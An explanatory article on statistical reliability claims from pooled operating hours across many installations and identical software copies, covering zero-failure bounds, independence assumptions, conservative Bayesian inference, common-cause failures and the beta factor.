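# Adding up operating experience across many installations and identical copies

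## What it means to add operating hours together

Operating experience is the record of how a product has behaved in service, rather than in design reviews or on a test bench. Manufacturers and safety assessors often add up the hours that every copy of a product has run and quote the total. If a pump controller has run for a thousand hours in each of a thousand factories, it has a million hours of experience by this count. Such totals serve as evidence of reliability for industrial safety equipment, and the same arithmetic is used in claims about driverless car fleets and about AI models that run as many simultaneous instances.

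A copy, or instance, is one running example of a product, which for software means the same code running in one place. An installation, or site, is that place, with its own settings, equipment, users and workload. Unit-hours are running hours summed over all copies. The total can be large even if each copy has run only briefly. For example, 500 copies that run day and night reach 500,000 unit-hours in about six weeks. Whether that total supports a statement about reliability depends on a simple statistical model and on how well the product and its use fit the model.

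### Failure rates and two kinds of failure

A product that works continuously, such as a controller that regulates the temperature of a chemical reactor, has a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A product that acts only when needed, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run fails. A run, or demand, is one occasion on which a copy of the product has to do its job. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the household fuse as an example of a device that needs both figures, because it carries current all day and breaks the circuit in the rare event of an overload.

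Hardware fails partly at random, because parts of the same design corrode, crack and wear out at different times. A systematic fault is a mistake in design or code, present in every copy, that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Software has no parts that wear out, so its faults are systematic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives this as a reason not to apply hardware statistics to software at all, and the only reliability figure it would give a program is 1 or 0.

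The usual reply is that the randomness lies in the inputs. A deterministic program either always fails on a given input or never does, but nobody knows which input will arrive next. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, pictures this as an urn full of balls. Each ball represents one execution of the program and is marked with the number of its input. It is white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. Balls are drawn at random, so the probability of failure on demand is the share of balls that are black. This probability depends on both the program and how it is used. If a program mishandles only one input, and a new plant sends that input ten times as often, the probability of failure rises tenfold without any change to the code.

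### Separate runs and continuous operation

The standard model for separate runs is the Bernoulli process, the mathematics of repeated coin tosses. It assumes that the outcomes of successive demands are independent and that the probability of failure, p, is the same for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) state these assumptions in *Letter to the Editor*, a reply to Daniels and Tudor, and find both plausible for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands. Under these assumptions, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, and the average number of runs up to and including the first failure is 1/p.

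The Poisson process is the counterpart for continuous operation. Failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, and the number in one stretch of time is independent of what happens outside it. The chance that a copy runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). The Bernoulli process approaches the Poisson process when runs are very frequent and each has a very small chance of failing. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because "continuous" control software samples its inputs hundreds of times a second.

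A Poisson process is also memoryless. If the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours, a copy that has already run for 900 hours without failing will still run for another 1,000 hours, on average, before it fails.

Now take several copies that run for t₁, t₂, … t_k hours. If they fail independently and at the same rate, the chance that none of them fails is the product of the separate chances:

e^(−λt₁) × e^(−λt₂) × … × e^(−λt_k) = e^(−λ(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k)) = e^(−λT)

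The individual times drop out, and only their sum T remains. This is the whole mathematical justification for adding hours. Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF)* therefore uses the total test time in its calculation and leaves out the number of units. Separate runs add up in the same way, because (1 − p)^n₁ × (1 − p)^n₂ = (1 − p)^(n₁ + n₂).

However, converting between hours and runs requires further information. Ladkin (2022) points out in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that three hours of operation might contain no demands, one demand or 500. An emergency shutdown system that has stood ready for a million hours without a demand has no record of success on demand.

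### The bound from a record without failures

Engineers ordinarily estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the operating hours. With no failures, the estimated rate is zero, which is implausibly low, and the mean time between failures can't be calculated because that would mean dividing by zero. *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* raises this problem for defence test programmes. Engineers therefore calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

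If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which shrinks as λ grows. For a chosen confidence level c, the bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 1 − c:

e^(−λT) = 1 − c, and so λ = −ln(1 − c)/T

The numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, at 95% confidence and −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, at 99%. So after T hours without failure, the rate is below 3.0/T with 95% confidence and below 4.6/T with 99%. For n separate runs without failure, dividing the same numerators by n gives a close approximation to the bound on the probability of failure on demand, provided n is large. There is only an upper bound because, as Littlewood and Strigini remark, a user wants to know that the failure probability is small enough, not that it exceeds some other figure.

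"95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 records of this length would be free of failures. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more simply as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, that reading also requires an assumption, made before seeing the record, about how likely different rates are, though an analyst who assumes at the start that all rates are equally likely gets the same number.

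Suppose 500 installations have each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, for a total of 500,000 unit-hours. The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3.0/500,000, or six failures per million hours. At 99% confidence it is about nine per million. Six per million corresponds to a mean time between failures of about 167,000 hours, or 19 years, although no copy has run for longer than six weeks. At that rate, a given copy would have a 0.6% chance of failing in its next 1,000 hours, and the 500 installations together would average three failures in their next 500,000 hours, so a record with no failures is compatible with several failures over the next period of equal length.

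A single failure does not by itself oblige the analyst to start again, although Daniels and Tudor write that it does. With one failure in the record, the numerator at 95% confidence rises from 3.0 to about 4.7, and the bound in the example rises from six to about 9.5 in a million. The analyst has to start again once the program is repaired, because the corrected program is a new release (one specific version of a software product) and the old hours were accumulated on its predecessor.

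Hardware can fit the model badly too. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* works through a textbook example of 70 fans that each ran for 200 hours without failure. Those 14,000 unit-hours give a mean life of at least about 4,670 hours, at 95% confidence. But fan bearings wear, and 200 hours may be too short for the wear to show.

### The "proven in use" claim

Sums of this kind have a formal role in safety certification. In IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment, "proven in use" is the term for the argument that a component has worked long enough in one place for engineers to rely on it in another. Annex D of Part 7 gives statistical guidance, including a table built on the factors 3.0 and 4.6.

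The argument is appealing. Ladkin describes a company whose software-based sensors predate the standard and have run for decades without a software failure. To comply by the normal route, the company would have to rewrite the software, replacing a program that has a long, good record with one that has no record.

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guide to replace Annex D, which they found sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had also told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers wanted simply to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level. In the guide's main example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on a real-time operating system (one that must respond within fixed time limits) and wants to run critical software on it. That total is more than enough, but it is hard to say what counts as one run. An operating system keeps information in memory, so its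 behaviour at any moment can depend on everything that has happened since it started. The only plausible candidate for an independent run is the whole stretch from start-up to shutdown, with the complete time-stamped stream of inputs as a single input. The 100 million hours then contain only as many runs as there are start-ups in the logs. Even a restart may not clear everything, because the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uninitialised at start-up as a seed for random numbers, so some data from the previous session can survive.

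Ladkin and Littlewood go further and require that future use repeat exactly the input streams in the logs, which no one could show. This is stricter than the model requires. Past and future inputs must come from the same distribution, but a random sample can represent a distribution without containing every member of it, and Littlewood and Strigini ask only for a proper sample of future conditions. In practice, someone still has to show that the new plant will put the same kind of load on the operating system as the old ones did.

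Annex D nonetheless recommends its approach for operating systems in particular. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calls the sentence recommending this "woefully misleading". A third edition is close, and its draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has new subsections on when operating history is a guide to future use and on difficulties with the modelling. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

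### Two claims from one total

People use totals in unit-hours to support two different claims. One is about how often a given copy fails, which matters to the owner of a single controller. The other is about how often many copies fail at once, which matters to anyone who depends on the whole fleet, such as a grid operator or an insurer.

Two fleets can have the same failure rate per copy but differ completely in whether their copies fail together. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Suppose 500 copies are running, and each fails once every four years, on that date. The average is one failure per copy in 35,064 hours, or about 29 in a million per hour. If the copies failed independently at that rate, one of them would fail roughly every three days while the others kept running. With the leap-year fault, all 500 fail on the same day every four years, with no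 failures in between.

The example also shows how the bound can mislead. If the 500 installations had each collected their 1,000 hours during the same autumn, none would have encountered the date, and the sum would have put the rate below six in a million, about a fifth of the true average. Ladkin answers that no one may draw conclusions about dates the program has not yet encountered. This is correct as a defence of the model, but it is less help to a buyer who receives only the total, because you can't tell from a figure of 500,000 hours which dates or inputs it covers.

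For events that affect the whole fleet, the relevant measure is often calendar exposure, the time the fleet existed, counted once however many copies were running. In the example, that is 1,000 hours, not 500,000. Engineers who combine two protective channels already estimate shared causes of failure separately. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* illustrates this with two channels of different design, each with a one-in-a-thousand probability of dangerous failure per demand. Separate faults in both channels account for about one dangerous failure in a million demands. The allowance for a cause that disables both at once is ten in a million, about nine-tenths of the total.

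### Assumptions behind the sum

The 500 installations support a rate below six in a million per hour only if all of the following hold:

- Every copy has the same failure rate. This normally requires a single release throughout, and sites that are alike in whatever affects failure.
- The rate is constant, so that a copy's first hour and its ten-thousandth count equally.
- Copies and runs are independent once the true failure rate is fixed. Correlated runs carry less information than their number suggests.
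- Nothing carries over from one run to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a counter that works 65,535 times and causes a failure on the next run; a program that resets its memory before each run avoids this.
- Future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give the case of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination is absent from the operating history, a new site happens to send it now and then, and the software stops doing its job each time.
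- The analyst knows everything that affects the product. Developers once assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals; the assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working.
- Someone noticed and recorded every failure, including those that another failure masked.
- The logged hours are hours in which the function in question was actually at work.

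## When runs of identical copies count as separate evidence

If a thousand pocket calculators of one model all give the right answer to 7 × 8, the last 999 answers add almost nothing to the first, because the calculators run the same program on the same input. Someone could object to pooling operating hours on the same grounds, arguing that a thousand copies of one program are one piece of evidence and their experience should count once.

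The objection is correct about the calculators, because they all received the same sum. It would fail if each calculator received its own sum, picked at random from those that people type in. A thousand calculators would then test the program as thoroughly as one calculator given a thousand such sums.

### Independence once the failure probability is fixed

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, attributes uncertainty about software failure both to unpredictable inputs and to not knowing which inputs would make the program fail. The second uncertainty is the same for all copies, and for a given release and pattern of use it can be expressed as one unknown number, the probability of failure p. The inputs, however, are new in each run. Conditional independence means that runs are independent once p is fixed.

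As long as p, the probability that a run fails, is unknown, each result changes what an engineer should expect of the next. Suppose the engineer thinks p is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand, and 50 runs then succeed. The chance of that is 0.5% if p is one in ten and 95% if p is one in a thousand, so the probability that p is one in ten falls from 50% to about 0.5%. The likelihood of n failure-free runs on independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)^n, so the calculation is the same whether one copy made all 50 runs or 50 copies made one each. If the runs had come from 50 different programs, each with its own p, each result would have been much weaker evidence about the other programs.

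Ladkin wrote the urn paper partly to correct two mistakes about this model. An anonymous reliability expert had claimed that the standard confidence figures hold only if all inputs are equally likely, and only for software that uses no internal memory. Inputs need not be equally likely, because a more common input appears on more balls in the urn and each ball still has the same chance of being drawn. The software may also use any amount of memory during a run, provided that every run begins from the same initial state.

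A representative sample should contain an input many times if users often send it, so this kind of repetition does no harm. Repetition is a problem when one event sends the same input to many copies, as when a laboratory runs a single test script on every machine.

### How runs come to depend on each other

Near-identical inputs can undermine the independence of runs as much as identical ones. A flight control program reads its sensors many times a second, and each reading is close to the one before. Inputs that trigger a given fault often lie close together too, in what engineers call a failure region. Once the aircraft's path enters such a region, the next reading is likely to fall inside it as well, so failures come in bursts. Strigini and Littlewood add two other causes of these bursts. A failure may corrupt data that the program keeps for its next run, or it may be a sign that the computer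 is overloaded, which also puts the next run at risk.

All of these make failures cluster, and the effect on a reliability estimate depends on whether they cluster in testing or in service. Positive correlation among test runs makes the estimated probability of failure too optimistic. Correlation in service makes a prediction of mission success too pessimistic if it uses a correct p but assumes independence. Suppose p is one in a thousand per reading and a mission has 1,000 readings. If failures were independent, 37% of missions would finish without one. If they came in bursts of ten, about 90% would, because the same number of failures would be concentrated in far fewer missions. With correlation in both testing and service, the prediction may err in either direction.

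The usual remedy is to choose a longer stretch of operation as the run, such as a whole mission phase for a spacecraft. If bursts are far apart, an engineer can instead count each burst as one event and estimate how often bursts begin. This rate is the right measure if the first failure would end the mission, but not if each failure loses a photograph, because the owner then needs to know how many failures a burst contains.

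Strigini and Littlewood discuss a telephone switch, where the natural run is a single call. Calls are not independent, because each one changes the switch's billing data and its list of busy lines, an event in one town brings many calls to that town, and a call from X to Y may prompt Y to ring someone else. Strictly, the testers would have to restart the switch in a realistic random state for every test. In practice they assume that one call has little effect on whether the next fails, and that any effect soon fades. They test unusual traffic patterns separately, and they assume that the local area code makes no difference. These assumptions save a lot of work, but each could be wrong. For example, a switch in an area with a two-digit code might behave differently from one in an area with a three-digit code.

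### The design effect and the effective sample size

Survey statisticians meet a similar problem when they interview several members of each household, whose answers tend to agree. Their standard correction applies to runs in clusters of m, where the clusters are independent and any two runs in the same cluster have correlation r. When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a run fails if another run in its cluster has failed. Because r is the correlation with p held fixed, it does not increase because all copies share an unknown p.

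Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each run then has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures in a cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information.

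A million runs in 1,000 clusters of 1,000, with a correlation r of 0.1 within each cluster, have a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9 and an effective sample of about 9,900. If none of the runs failed, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is about 300 in a million, compared with three in a million if the runs were independent. Making the clusters larger barely helps, because a cluster can never count as more than 1/r independent runs, or ten in this case. Ten times as many runs per cluster would raise the effective sample to just under 10,000, while ten times as many clusters would raise it to about 99,000. Even a correlation of 0.001 would reduce the original million runs to an effective sample of about 500,000.

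The formula is only a rough guide when no failure has occurred. It describes the spread of an estimated proportion, whereas the bound from a clean record depends on the chance that whole clusters pass, and clusters with the same r can differ greatly in that respect. Two examples, both with a correlation of 0.1, show how far apart the answers can be:

- In a tenth of the clusters, all 1,000 runs receive the same input. The other 900 clusters still supply 900,000 independent runs, and the bound is about 3.3 in a million.
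- A rare condition affects whole clusters, and each run in an affected cluster has a one-in-ten chance of failing. An affected cluster is then almost certain to show a failure, so the record amounts to 1,000 observations of whether the condition was present. The bound is about 300 in a million.

The effective sample of 9,900 fits the second case and is about 90 times too small for the first. It is also close to the worst case that a correlation of 0.1 allows, so the formula is cautious if r is right. But the engineer can't estimate r from a record without failures and has to get it elsewhere, for example from harder tests that produce failures.

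### Extracting independent runs from operating records

Instead of correcting for dependence, an analyst can discard the dependent runs. Söhnlein and Saglietti, of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describe how to do this with records of software already in service. Besides the usual conditions for deriving a bound from failure-free runs, they require the probability of failure to be roughly the same across all inputs, which they consider realistic for a component that does only a few things. If all the conditions hold, 46,052 successful runs are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in 10,000.

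The procedure was applied to a software-based automatic gear control system in an industrial research project. The analyst first picks one function of the software and describes each run using only the inputs that matter to that function. The analyst then searches the records for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on what went before, uses these to work out how often each kind of demand arises, and extracts a set of independent runs in the same proportions. Finally, the analyst checks the extracted runs for errors, calculates the bound and, if there are too few runs, collects more.

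This filtering can greatly shrink a record. A log of ten million gear changes, at about 200 per journey, covers 50,000 journeys. If only separate journeys are independent, that is barely enough for the one-in-10,000 claim. The analyst could take one gear change at random from each journey, without looking at the outcomes, to get a bound per gear change, or treat each journey as a single run to get a bound per journey. Söhnlein and Saglietti do not report how much of the gear control record remained after filtering, which is what a manufacturer would most want to know before trying the method.

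The added condition is stricter than the mathematics requires, because p is an average over all inputs. Uniformity would matter only if the component moved to a product with a different mix of inputs.

### The dispute over Bernoulli trials

The software community has not agreed that any of this is legitimate, and standards differ too. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evaluation of software, while DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, warns safety assessors not to treat its software levels as failure rates. Daniels and Tudor side with the aviation standard and call the use of a Bernoulli process for software "fundamentally flawed". They accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but think it is usually unwarranted to assume that the probability of success is the same every time.

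Ladkin replies that they never define the trial. A trial needs a starting state, an input that triggers it and an outcome. Asking for the probability that software succeeds "every time it is executed", without specifying a starting state, is like asking for the chance that a healthy man of 60 dies while taking two steps forward. The answer depends on whether he is standing in his garden or on the parapet of a 50-storey building.

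Ladkin's example is a simplified device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It monitors one signal line and must issue a shutdown command if the line stays high for a set time. It then resets all its memory to zero, so each trigger counts as a separate trial. The risk of a shutdown without a trigger needs a separate, continuous-time model. Both sides agree that without a reset, a program with an overflowing counter does not produce Bernoulli trials.

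Daniels and Tudor disagree with Ladkin more deeply about the environment. They ask how the probability of success can stay constant when a program's surroundings keep changing, often in subtle ways. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on software behaviour. Ladkin answers with the example of a manufacturer that has tested its coins indoors in summer, while a customer wants to toss them in a beer garden on winter evenings. The time of day can't plausibly affect a toss, but wind may well do so, so the manufacturer has to consider the possible causes one by one and test those that might matter. This works for a reactor protection system, which engineers have studied for decades. It is much harder for a record pooled from a thousand sites, because someone would have to consider the causes at each site.

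Daniels and Tudor also point out that defects cluster in code. In one numerical library, typically 80% of the components had none. Finding one defect is therefore a sign of others nearby, and they doubt that failure models can allow for this. Ladkin does not see what clustering has to do with Bernoulli trials. That objection is right for an unchanged program, because the probability p covers all the faults, wherever they are. Clustering undermines independence only when inputs that reach the same faulty component tend to arrive one after another.

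Ladkin holds that a million copies with one trial each and one copy with a million trials define the same Bernoulli process, or very nearly the same. Given a proper reset and independent inputs, this follows from the likelihood (1 − p)^n. Daniels and Tudor's examples are good evidence that real software often violates these conditions, but they do not show that the conditions are impossible to meet. Whether a particular fleet's record meets them is therefore a question of fact, and often nobody can settle it with certainty.

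### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who is fairly sure, but not certain, that runs are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of p before testing, and updates it as results come in. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the parts they can justify and report the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those parts would give after the tests.

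Suppose an assessor can justify 75% confidence that p is at most one in 100,000, and the target is one in 10,000. If runs are certainly independent, the worst prior puts 75% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and 25% just above the target. Programs in the second group miss the target by so little that they are hard to distinguish from good ones. After n failure-free runs, the confidence that the program meets the target is

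0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

It reaches 95% after about 20,500 runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior allowing only two values of p is the most cautious reading of the assessor's beliefs for one particular claim. The assessor does not believe that p is limited to those values. Assessing the chance of surviving the next thousand runs, instead of a bound on p, would require a different worst case.

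The method can also cover doubts about independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: the probability of failure p, and the probability, here called q, that a failure is followed by another failure. If q equals p, the runs are independent. If q is larger, failures and successes both come in streaks, and if it is smaller, they tend to alternate. For p to stay the same from run to run, the chance that a success is followed by a failure must be (1 − q)p/(1 − p). The likelihood of n successes in a row is therefore

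(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

When q = p, the likelihood reduces to (1 − p)^n. At the other extreme, q = 1, the first outcome always repeats, so the likelihood is 1 − p for any n. A program with p just above one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

Salako and Zhao set a target of one in 10,000, a figure once used in assessing a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. They imagine three assessors whose initial confidence that the software meets the target is 60%, 63% and 83%. Each gives a 5% chance that runs are positively correlated and another 5% chance that they are negatively correlated. At first, conservative confidence is almost the same as confidence under independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence under independence rises towards certainty, while conservative confidence grows more slowly,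 peaks and then falls towards zero. The two stay close longest for the assessor who was most confident at the start.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. The 75% stays at one in 100,000. The remaining 25% goes to a program just above the target, with 20% for one whose runs are independent and 5% for one whose first outcome repeats forever.

| Failure-free runs | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
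|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90% (the peak) |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Early successes mainly reduce the 20%, because an independent program that misses the target would probably have failed by then. Later successes also count against the good program. With p at one in 100,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 runs but less than a one-in-20,000 chance of passing a million. The repeating program passes with 99.99% probability however many runs there are, so it eventually becomes the only plausible explanation left. Salako and Zhao prove that the same decline occurs in their model whenever there is any doubt about positive correlation. Doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect, because alternating outcomes would have produced failures.

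Each point on the curve is a lower limit on confidence, so the result does not mean that reliable software becomes less reliable as it passes more tests. The prior behind the curve puts the whole 5% on the most damaging kind of correlation and leaves out the chance that p is far below one in 100,000. Still, real testing can resemble the case of the repeating program. The test inputs may all be easy, or the oracle (the procedure that decides whether an output is correct) may overlook failures. In either case, a longer run of successes would not indicate a better program.

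### Ways to keep confidence from falling

More testing of the same kind will not help, so the assessor has to rule out the pessimistic explanations directly. Planting known faults in the software would show whether the oracle notices them, and comparing test inputs with service logs would show whether the tests are too easy. If the assessor can exclude positive correlation, confidence again rises towards certainty. Setting an upper limit on the correlation may be enough. In the Klotz model, n failure-free runs count as about (1 − q)n independent ones. If failures come in bursts that average two runs, q is 0.5 and the runs count as half as many independent ones. With q limited to 0.5, the simplified calculation gives 99.9% confidence after 100,000 runs, up from 85%.

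Evidence that the software may contain no faults also prevents the decline. Fault-free software is plausible for some simple protection systems. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who is 70% confident that the software is fault-free. A fault-free program passes any number of tests, so it never becomes an unlikely explanation for a long run of passes. The assessor's confidence then rises to a ceiling, about 93% if there is a 5% doubt about positive correlation. To reach 99%, the assessor would have to reduce that doubt to about 0.7%.

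Small doubts about independence can matter even more when the software cannot be fault-free. In one example, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 on the probability of failure per test, at 99% confidence, if the tests are independent. A doubt of about a third of one percent about their independence raises that bound to one in ten, more than 2,000 times as high.

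A few failures among successes can help, because they rule out the most damaging explanation, that the software repeats its first outcome for ever. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, although this takes many more successful runs. Whether it does depends heavily on the assessor's initial beliefs. If the doubt about positive correlation was at least as large as the confidence that the developers had met their own reliability goal, a few isolated failures leave the conservative confidence at zero permanently. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) contains a similar result for software that monitors a vehicle for unsafe driving. It compares four sets of assumptions that all give the same bound as long as nothing fails. Under one of them, no finite number of further successes can restore the assessor's confidence after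 a single failure.

The Klotz model can't represent seasonal patterns or a software update, because each outcome depends directly only on the one before and the strength of that dependence never changes. It also describes a single sequence of runs, whereas a fleet produces many. If 50,000 copies start separately on independent inputs and make two runs each, the repeating program would have to start with a success in every copy to finish without a failure. The chance of that is about 0.7%, compared with 99.99% for one copy, and the simplified calculation gives 99.9% confidence after the 100,000 runs. Spreading runs over many copies therefore protects against dependence within a copy, but not against a faulty oracle shared by all 50,000 copies or a single cause that can make them all fail together.

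## Shared causes that make every copy fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several copies fail. For example, a plant that keeps its spare pump next to the main one will lose both if the room floods. Copies of a program can run on different continents and still fail together, because they may contain the same mistake, receive the same message or rely on the same server.

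### Faults, triggers and services

Every copy of a release contains the same systematic faults, but these alone don't make the copies fail together. A tax program might miscalculate one rare combination of income and allowances. Its users would enter that combination on different days, so their copies would fail on different days, and adding up operating hours would work as well as it does for hardware.

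Copies fail together when one trigger reaches them all at the same moment. The trigger can be a date, as in the leap-year example, a broadcast message or an overnight update. It does no harm unless the program has a fault that it activates, so a program that handles 29 February correctly keeps running that day.

A shared service can stop copies that have no fault of their own. If a thousand delivery robots get their directions from one server, all of them stop when the server does, and so do robots of a different make that use it. Testing the robots' own software would not reveal this risk unless the tests covered what happens when the server stops responding.

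### The same average, spread differently

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 copies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures per day is the sum of those chances, which is one, whether or not the copies fail independently.

The spread around that average depends on whether the copies fail independently. If they do, about 37% of days pass without a failure, and ten or more copies fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If they always fail together, 999 days in 1,000 pass without a failure, and all 1,000 copies stop on the same day about once every 2.7 years. The variance of the daily count is about one when failures are independent and about 1,000 when the copies always fail together. This 1,000-fold increase matches the design effect for a cluster of 1,000 with a correlation of 1.

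### A failure-free year with a million copies

Now suppose a million copies each run for a year (8,760 hours) without a failure. They accumulate 8.76 billion unit-hours, and dividing 3.0 by that total gives an upper bound of about 3.4 failures in 10 billion hours at 95% confidence. At that rate, a copy would fail about once in 333,000 years.

To see what this leaves out, let *a* be the rate at which a copy fails from causes that affect it alone, and *b* the rate of events that strike all N copies at once. The chance that a copy gets through T hours without a failure of its own is e^(−aT), and for N copies it is e^(−NaT). The chance that no shared event occurs is e^(−bT). This factor enters only once, because the copies all live through the same T hours. The chance of a clean record is therefore

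e^(−NaT) × e^(−bT) = e^(−(Na + b)T)

Setting this to 5% gives Na + b = 3.0/T. If there are no shared causes, b is zero and the bound on *a* is 3.0/(NT), the usual result. If all failures come from shared causes, *a* is zero and the bound on *b* is 3.0/T, which does not depend on the number of copies. Exposure to shared causes is measured in calendar time, here 8,760 hours, so the bound is about 3.4 in 10,000 per hour, or three events a year.

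Each of those events stops every copy. A copy's total failure rate is *a* + *b*, so the record is compatible with three failures a year for each copy, a million times the apparent bound. The apparent bound is therefore wrong even for an owner who cares about only one copy. Without other evidence about *b*, running a million copies for a year gives no tighter limit on *a* + *b* than running one copy for the same year.

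Less extreme cases also cause trouble. If a shared event occurs once every two years on average, the fleet has a 61% chance of getting through its first year without one. If it does, each copy's failure rate is still about 170,000 times the bound calculated from unit-hours.

Many shared causes affect only part of a fleet, such as the copies in one city or on one mobile network. What the clean year limits directly is the number of failure events, of whatever size, to about three a year. The bound for a single copy then depends on how many copies each event stops:

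| Copies stopped by each event | Upper bound on one copy's failure rate, per hour | Mean time between failures for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 in 10 billion | 333,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 in 10 million | 333 years |
| 100,000 | 3.4 in 100,000 | 3.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 | 4 months |

A fleet with no failures provides no information about which row applies.

Using the top row has become more tempting as copies have become cheap. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a flight system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The two NASA researchers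 concluded that such testing was infeasible, because these systems were so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten. A million copies of a phone app or a car's software would cut the wait to about 14 months. But dividing by the number of copies assumes that they fail independently, and making more copies does not remove the causes of failure they share.

### The beta factor

Engineers who build backup systems have long needed a way to put shared causes into their calculations. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's failure rate that comes from causes which strike all units together. In the notation above,

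β = b/(a + b)

Suppose a boiler has two identical pressure sensors, either of which can shut it down. Each sensor fails twice per million hours, and a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so each is out of action for a thousandth of the time. If the sensors failed independently, both would be out of action for about one millionth of the time. With β at 5%, separate causes account for about 0.9 millionths (0.00095 × 0.00095), but shared causes add 50 millionths (0.05 × 0.001). The boiler is therefore unprotected for about 50 times as long as the independent calculation suggests. A third sensor would almost eliminate the time lost to separate causes but would not reduce the time lost to shared causes.

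For hardware, β is commonly a few per cent. The allowance for shared causes in the earlier example of two protective channels corresponds to a β of 1%. Good engineering can keep β low. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the units have separate housings and power supplies, and are electrically isolated and shielded from their surroundings.

It is tempting to apply such a figure to a fleet. With β fixed in advance, the condition for the bound becomes

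[N(1 − β) + β] × λT = 3.0

where λ is a copy's total failure rate. For a million copies and a β of 1%, the bound after a clean year is about 3.5 in 10 billion per hour, almost exactly what simple pooling gives. The difficulty disappears, but only because the analyst has assumed it away. A β of 1% also implies that events striking the whole fleet occur less than once in 33 million years, and no one can learn that from a single year. By fixing the ratio, the analyst has used the absence of separate failures as evidence about shared ones.

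The ratio is unlikely to stay fixed. Engineers estimate β from equipment that fails fairly often for ordinary reasons. As they eliminate those ordinary failures, *a* shrinks, and β rises unless *b* shrinks just as fast. A very reliable product may therefore have a high β, because most of its few remaining failures are shared.

If two identical copies of a program start in the same state and process the same data, any input that makes one fail makes the other fail too, so *a* is close to zero and β approaches 1. The same program running in two households with unrelated inputs may have a β near zero. β therefore depends on both the program and how inputs reach its copies.

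The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example of identical software failing on identical inputs. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup, and both ran the same software. During the flight, a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed became too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it. The backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, according to BTW Media. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

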